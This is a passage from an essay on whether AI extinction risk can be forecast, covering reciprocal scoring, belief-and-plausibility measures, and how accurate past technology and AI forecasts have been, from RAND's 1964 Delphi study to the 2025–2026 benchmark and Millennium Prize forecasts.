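Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question if nobody will ever check the answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed checking it against the answers of other good forecasters. Organisers divide people with strong records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn bigger rewards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended the method for existential risks, and the XPT used it for questions that would take too long to resolve.

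Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers would not obviously produce honest ones. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three write 0, they win without doing any work, and nobody can gain by changing their answer. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. The others can then win only by doing it too.

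To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten things that would be known within weeks, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group could win a prize for being close to the actual outcome, the second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third through a random draw. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which also included the ranges people gave, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

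A second study used the method on a question whose answer nobody could check. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). This agreement does not show that the forecasts were accurate. The forecasters' median estimate for 2020 with no new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. They also expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, perhaps because the real ones were often less strict.

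Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers, and finds the evidence for them too weak to recommend using them yet. Lehmann points out that the online experiment did not test reciprocal scoring in its pure form, because participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably assumed to be better informed than themselves. Trying to find the truth was therefore a sensible way to predict the superforecasters' answers. Two groups of equals might behave differently. In an experiment with a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. But a 2025 study that Lehmann cites found that scoring people against a combination of other people's answers improved their forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

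Private knowledge is another difficulty. Lehmann describes a game in which players win by labelling a picture in the same way. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx but expects others to write only "lynx" does best to write "lynx". Karger and colleagues answer that private knowledge matters less in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument does not apply to an AI researcher whose knowledge comes from unpublished work inside a company, because nobody on the other team could find it.

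Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions behind reciprocal scoring hold for AI extinction. If there is little evidence to find, working harder may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters can also now predict each other with less effort, by slightly adjusting the medians that the XPT published. More fundamentally, the method rewards shared mistakes. If the other group's median is a hundred times too high, the best-scoring answer is too. Reciprocal scoring may get people to think harder about extinction, but it cannot replace a record of accurate forecasts.

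### Reasons that citizens can inspect

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models. A forecaster's good record would not meet this standard, even if the probability were accurate, because the record does not explain the probability.

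They do not object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions, and think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record. For existential risk, they recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair criticism of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about restrictions, but it doesn't answer their demand that those who would restrict other people's freedom justify doing so. Someone who thinks that AI companies are putting everyone else in danger would instead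 ask the companies to justify themselves.

### The case for giving a number anyway

An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied in a personal capacity that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers just make theirs vaguer. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is making a forecast. If they say that restrictions would increase the risk, one can ask by how much, and if they say that a policy suits a range of estimates, one can ask what the range is.

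Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number at one point. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies that their upper limit for optimism is about 0.015%. This limit is not their estimate of the risk, but it suggests that they find it useful to distinguish between 15% and 0.015%, which is hard to do with words alone.

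Decisions can also imply a number. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a harm worth $1 trillion. A government that compares expected costs and rejects the precaution is treating the chance of the harm as less than 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that governments should not decide about extinction this way, because if the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability would justify almost any restriction. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinitesimal chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. A government that rejects a precaution might therefore be following a rule about how much evidence a restriction needs, without having any estimate of the probability.

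Numbers also make it easier to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In the Metaculus employee's example, a person gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person thinks such an attack is 1% likely. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already give 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The person's original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. The employee seems not to have noticed the mistake, but nobody could have found it if the person had only said "negligible" and "worrying".

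Forecasts of one-off events can be informative. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting that there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. One success is weak evidence, however. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for political events like this, which have some useful past comparisons, but they deny that it works for human extinction caused by AI.

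### Separating evidence from ignorance

A forecaster might think there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 5%. To get the best expected Brier score, they should report the weighted average, which is about 0.5%. This is 5,000 times the figure they think is most likely to be right, and a reader who sees only "0.5%" can't tell that it comes almost entirely from a possibility the forecaster considers only 10% likely.

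In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests keeping numbers but using more than one. Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star only to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls the "belief" in a star. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is the person's ignorance, and it disappears once they have seen every side.

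An expert on AI risk can similarly divide a total of 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its plausibility is 1 − *N*. Lohn shows how to combine the judgments of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends on how each expert divides the remaining 85% or 80% between *N* and *I*.

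- If the rest is ignorance, the experts' parts (*C*, *N*, *I*) are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). Multiplying their ignorance gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 and the plausibility is 1.
- If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the parts are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). The experts agree on a catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe to the extent of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is contradiction. A standard method called Dempster's rule removes the contradiction and rescales what is left, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04.

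The same two answers can therefore produce a belief of 32% or 4%. If a survey asks only for a percentage, readers cannot tell which its respondents meant. Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts have independent evidence, so it would exaggerate what two people know if they had read the same papers. For that case, Lohn recommends a rule that keeps the result between the two experts' numbers.

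This approach also has problems. Lohn converts the three parts back into a probability by dividing *C* by *C* + *N*, which gives the right answer of 1/3 for the die. But if an expert had slight evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and enormous ignorance, the formula would give a probability of 1, which is absurd. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining experts' judgments can give paradoxical results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, and does not claim that the new numbers would be more accurate than probabilities.

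Forecasts that give both a belief and a plausibility would also be harder to check. Standard scoring rules assume that a forecaster's belief is one precise probability, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains, so organisers cannot simply give a Brier score to the pair. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% probability has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Almost no outcome could prove this expert wrong. An official who hears both numbers knows how little evidence there is, but still has to decide whether to act. Lohn thinks that high plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for the evidence, and this expert has almost none.

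## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Many old technology forecasts named a year that has now passed, so they can be checked, unlike forecasts of human extinction. Researchers have counted how many came true in several collections, with results ranging from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from what each group of graders counted as correct.

### The RAND Delphi study of 1964

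The best-known early collection of forecasts comes from a Delphi study that RAND began in 1963. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people. Of these, 82 completed at least one questionnaire, including 35 who worked at RAND. Over four rounds, six panels considered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. For most items, they reported the panel's median estimate of the year by which the event had an even chance of happening.

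Decades later, Gordon (2016) reviewed the results in *The Delphi Method*. He lists 13 forecasts as on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, and five as big misses, including fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars. Gordon calls his review cursory, gives no grading rule, and leaves out most of the more than 100 items the panels considered, so these counts cannot be read as a score of 13 out of 18.

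Some of the successes were easy to forecast, since surgeons had already transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and US regulators had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. Others count as successes only on a generous reading. The science panel expected automated translators in the early 1970s. That forecast was almost exactly right if judged by the rough Russian–English system the US Air Force started using in 1970, but decades too early if judged by when ordinary people could get reliable translations. Gordon's list also includes "psychotropic drugs", but the panel's item was about widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities.

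At least one successful forecast was both difficult and specific. The panel was asked only when it would become feasible to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, and its median answer was 2000. In April 2000, French doctors reported that they had successfully treated infants with a severe immune deficiency by inserting a working gene into the infants' cells.

The space forecasts did much worse. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The panel was writing while the Apollo programme was growing, but NASA's budget peaked in 1966. Engineers might have managed a lunar base by 1984 if governments had kept funding it, so these forecasts failed at least partly because the panel misjudged politics. Since the forecasts shared this mistake about public spending, grading each one as a separate failure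 counts the same mistake several times.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later recruited eight judges to grade the predictions on a five-point scale, and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). An innovation passed if its average rating was at least the second-best grade, which meant a good prediction that had come true. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% passed.

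Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that responsible people considered each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90–95 of the 100 would happen. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably gave those on the main list higher chances. If they thought each innovation was 90% likely and 45% of them happened, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have scored better, at 0.25. Muehlhauser accepts that they may have meant something more modest, but even if they gave each innovation only a 65% chance, they would have scored about 0.29.

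The 45% also depends on who did the grading. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many innovations they accepted. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the list himself and judged that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. A lenient grader could have reported 74%. Graders can disagree even more when forecasters grade their own work. Hines mentions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his own predictions to be exactly right, whereas the blogger Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. They may have graded different sets of predictions, so leniency may not explain the whole gap.

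Albright found that the judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. They gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. If so, the successes in this field are not independent of one another, because Kahn and Wiener could get many forecasts right by being right about one trend, the falling cost of electronics.

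### Whether a technology arrives, and when

The highest score comes from forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any country had built and tested a complete system, was selling one, or had put one into use, even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found much the same split.

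This grading was fairly generous. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements. If a source said a technology might be available by 2020 provided that research went well, they rewrote this to say that it would be. That made the forecasts easier to grade, but it removed any record of how confident the forecasters had been. Some statements predicted only modest extensions of existing weapons. One predicted laser-guided tank ammunition, when the US Army had already used laser-guided artillery shells in the 1991 Gulf War. A few statements nearly contradicted each other. One source expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns, so the graders were likely to mark about half of these four statements correct whatever happened.

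Kott and Perconti stress a more serious limitation, which is that they did not count important technologies that no source had predicted. An army could be badly surprised even if every forecast it had read came true.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts larger errors (six years in either direction for a 20-year forecast). The rule also counts a technology that arrives too early as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

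Accuracy may not always fall with distance. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts of ten or more years from 16 documents, including those by Gordon and Helmer and by Kahn and Wiener. The forecasts covered population, energy, the environment and the economy as well as technology. Those more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those ten years ahead, and events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. However, her team had found 761 forecasts specific enough to grade, and lacked the time or reliable information to verify more than 300 of these. Events that agencies record every year are easier to verify and may also be easier to predict, in which case the 423 forecasts would look more accurate than the full 761.

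### Comparing experts with simple rules

Some forecasts are easy, so Helmer and Rescher wanted to compare experts with ordinary people. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy explains why it learned little from old forecasts and notes that such a comparison is rarely possible. A 1981 study of mental health care, which Kott and Perconti summarise, is a small exception. Its panel predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not, and was right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

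International politics offers a better test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated how likely particular borders were to change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

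Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first gives every change a probability of zero. The second gives every country the same probability, which is the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share at the time. Over 25 years, the change happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, so the first rule scores 0.12 and the second about 0.10.

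Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Over all three periods, their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply predicting proliferation more often. They probably did better partly because a weapons programme takes years and needs facilities that specialists know how to look for.

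Specialist knowledge did not make forecasts about borders more accurate. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the rule based on hindsight, so long-range forecasting was possible here too. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their results. They chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the years after 1997 were fairly calm. There are also very few independent cases. The five nuclear questions where the event happened involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, and Pakistan's 1998 tests were a response to India's a few weeks earlier. The results are good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast politics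 25 years ahead, but they don't show how many subjects are like nuclear proliferation and how many are like borders.

### Experts against trend lines

When something has been measured for many years, the obvious alternative to asking an expert is to extrapolate from the past data. Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. However, the two kinds of forecast were often about different things, so the trend forecasters may have had easier questions.

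In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past cost forecasts with forecasts from four simple statistical models. The forecasts covered six energy technologies, including solar panels and offshore wind. The models used only data from before each expert forecast, and assumed that costs would keep falling as they had before, either with time or with growing production. Both the experts and the models gave ranges that should have contained the true cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. But for almost every technology, costs fell more than either the experts or the models had expected.

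Gordon and Helmer's population panel was also less accurate than a trend extrapolation, at least for 2000. It expected 5.1 billion people that year, which Gordon and Helmer noted was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. Growth at 2% a year, roughly the rate in the early 1960s, would have given about 6.5 billion. The panel's forecast for 2100 was 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective published by RAND, counts this as a miss of about 80 years.

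Yet the panel was right that growth would slow. If the population had kept growing by 2% a year, it would exceed 45 billion in 2100, which no demographer now expects. The panel expected the slowdown too soon. A trend line can be more accurate than experts for decades and then fail badly, and the data may not show when that will happen.

### Predictions of human-level AI before 2012

Early forecasters of human-level AI could extrapolate computing power, but they had no agreed way to tell how much would be needed. Most gave a personal judgement. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed these judgements in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They used a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which contained 257 public statements about the future of AI going back to 1950. They could extract a single date for human-level AI from 95 of these statements,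 for example by taking the middle of a range.

More than a third of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. They reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and that both resembled older predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. Many people quoted this as evidence that AI researchers knew no more about the subject than anyone else.

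The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts later explained. The public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement, so an AI researcher who argued from a model of progress would have counted as a non-expert. In that column, 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, which exactly matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

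When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people outside these fields tended to give later ones. This corrects the claim that the groups' predictions were indistinguishable. It doesn't show which group was more accurate, because all the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 were wrong and the rest could not yet be graded.

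The correction did not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years. AI Impacts also found that predictions made before 2000 and those made after it put human-level AI about equally far in the future. This gives some support to the complaint that human-level AI is always about 25 years away, although the predicted dates have moved closer in surveys since 2022.

The collection may also exaggerate how early people expected human-level AI. It contains statements that people chose to make in public, and AI Impacts found that these gave earlier dates than surveys of similar people. People who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect none for a century. Famous predictions are also a poor guide to the average prediction, because people remember the ones that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. Kott and Perconti note that in 2014 the press widely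 praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about that year, but they know of nobody who has graded the whole set.

### Feasibility, dates and social effects

Long-range forecasts have the best record on whether a technology will be feasible, particularly when it extends something that already works. Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 and Albright's 80% for computing both come from forecasts of this kind. These results support taking forecasters seriously when they can point to a working method and a steady trend. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of technologies that need a new idea, such as human hibernation, where Kahn and Wiener did badly.

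Dates are harder to forecast than the technologies themselves. The panels of 1964 foresaw automated translation and gene therapy, but they also expected fusion power by 1986, and a reader could not have told from their answers which dates to trust. The 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found is the clearest reason not to plan around a single distant year. Mullins found that every method she studied did better than chance, so experts who name a year probably do too, but a wide range of years would usually reflect their uncertainty more honestly.

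Forecasts of social effects have the weakest record, partly because so few are precise enough to grade. Sackman thought most Delphi items of any kind were too imprecise to grade. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this forecast in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

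The social forecasts that graders can check are not reassuring. Mullins found that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce during the 1970s. Almost all its members thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Computers spread through American offices much as the panel foresaw, but the number of clerical workers kept growing throughout the decade.

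## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been, and do they tell us whom to trust?

The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival, avoided many of the problems with grading older forecasts by asking for probabilities and fixing the questions in advance. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The organisers hoped the results would show whom to believe about the distant future, on which participants disagreed widely.

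### The first XPT results

Both experts and superforecasters had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Three of the tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

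On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts if the tests were independent. But better language models raised the results on all four, so a single mistake may explain why the superforecasters did worse on every test.

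Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. In these examples the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

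Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

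However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

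### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate participants showed no clear tendency to give higher or lower estimates. The resolved questions are therefore little help in choosing between someone who thinks extinction is a serious risk and someone who thinks it is negligible.

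The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about the long run. Nobody can yet measure their long-run accuracy because the long-run questions have not resolved, so the comparison does not show that short-run skill is useless over the long run.

The institute could also have missed a weak correlation between skill and risk estimates. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be distinguishable from chance. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions. If it accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which the institute would probably have missed, while one of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which it would probably have detected.

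More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether people who did well over three years also did well over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people across most mental work. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will, and experts gave 9%. Even an excellent record in 2030 would leave 70 years between the tested forecasts and those about 2100.

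A separate survey also found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the future. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in the survey Dean and Lifland described. Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than people who expected this later, but the difference could be due to chance.

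The two groups might score alike because people can agree about near-term benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how much we can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards AGI. Two people like this could make identical forecasts for next year's benchmarks, and we couldn't then use the results to decide which of them to believe about AGI.

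### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 forecasters were mostly accurate about benchmarks and much less so about AI's effects outside the laboratory:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
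| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and later ones were about 10% too high. The median of all the forecasts fell between the two.

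Some participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, so they were very well calibrated. The ranges for revenue contained it only 58% of the time. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8-fold. The participants were not a typical group. Most had heard of the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and they expected unusually fast progress, but they still badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

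LEAP's benchmark forecasts became outdated even faster. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. According to Todd, who took part in the panel, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In late 2025, the panel's experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

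The LiveCodeBench miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The best earlier models had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the progress that experts had expected to take five years amounted to four more problems.

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd also checked his own forecasts and found that in his two clear misses he had expected much slower progress than occurred.

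Todd thought the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, things they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent public predictions, is harsher. By August 2026 it had resolved five predictions and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions are too few to support a general conclusion, and these were chosen for their prominence. The two assessments also differ partly because Todd treats an event that comes a year late as a near miss, while the website treats it as a failure.

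### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the LEAP organisers asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

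AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the computer-checked proof the next day.

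Even so, the question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. The Clay institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president said that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

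If the question resolves as "no", the experts' 10% forecast will have an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been only whether AI would produce a correct proof by 2027, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. He was not especially pessimistic about the mathematics, since his 40% forecast for 2030 was about twice the panel's median.

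The forecasters' written reasons are more informative here than their scores will be, because people who gave low forecasts for different reasons will score equally well for 2027. Some relied on the two-year wait, which was a sound argument for that year. Others argued that current AI could not make the conceptual advances such problems require, and the two proofs have refuted that argument.

People may still argue over the question for 2030. The AI's contribution counts as substantial help only if a panel of five mathematicians judges that it was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the proof is correct, someone could object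 that people were able to do this without AI.

The waiting period does not explain why other forecasts were wrong. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when it would be feasible for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of these. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

### Should forecasts be corrected for past errors?

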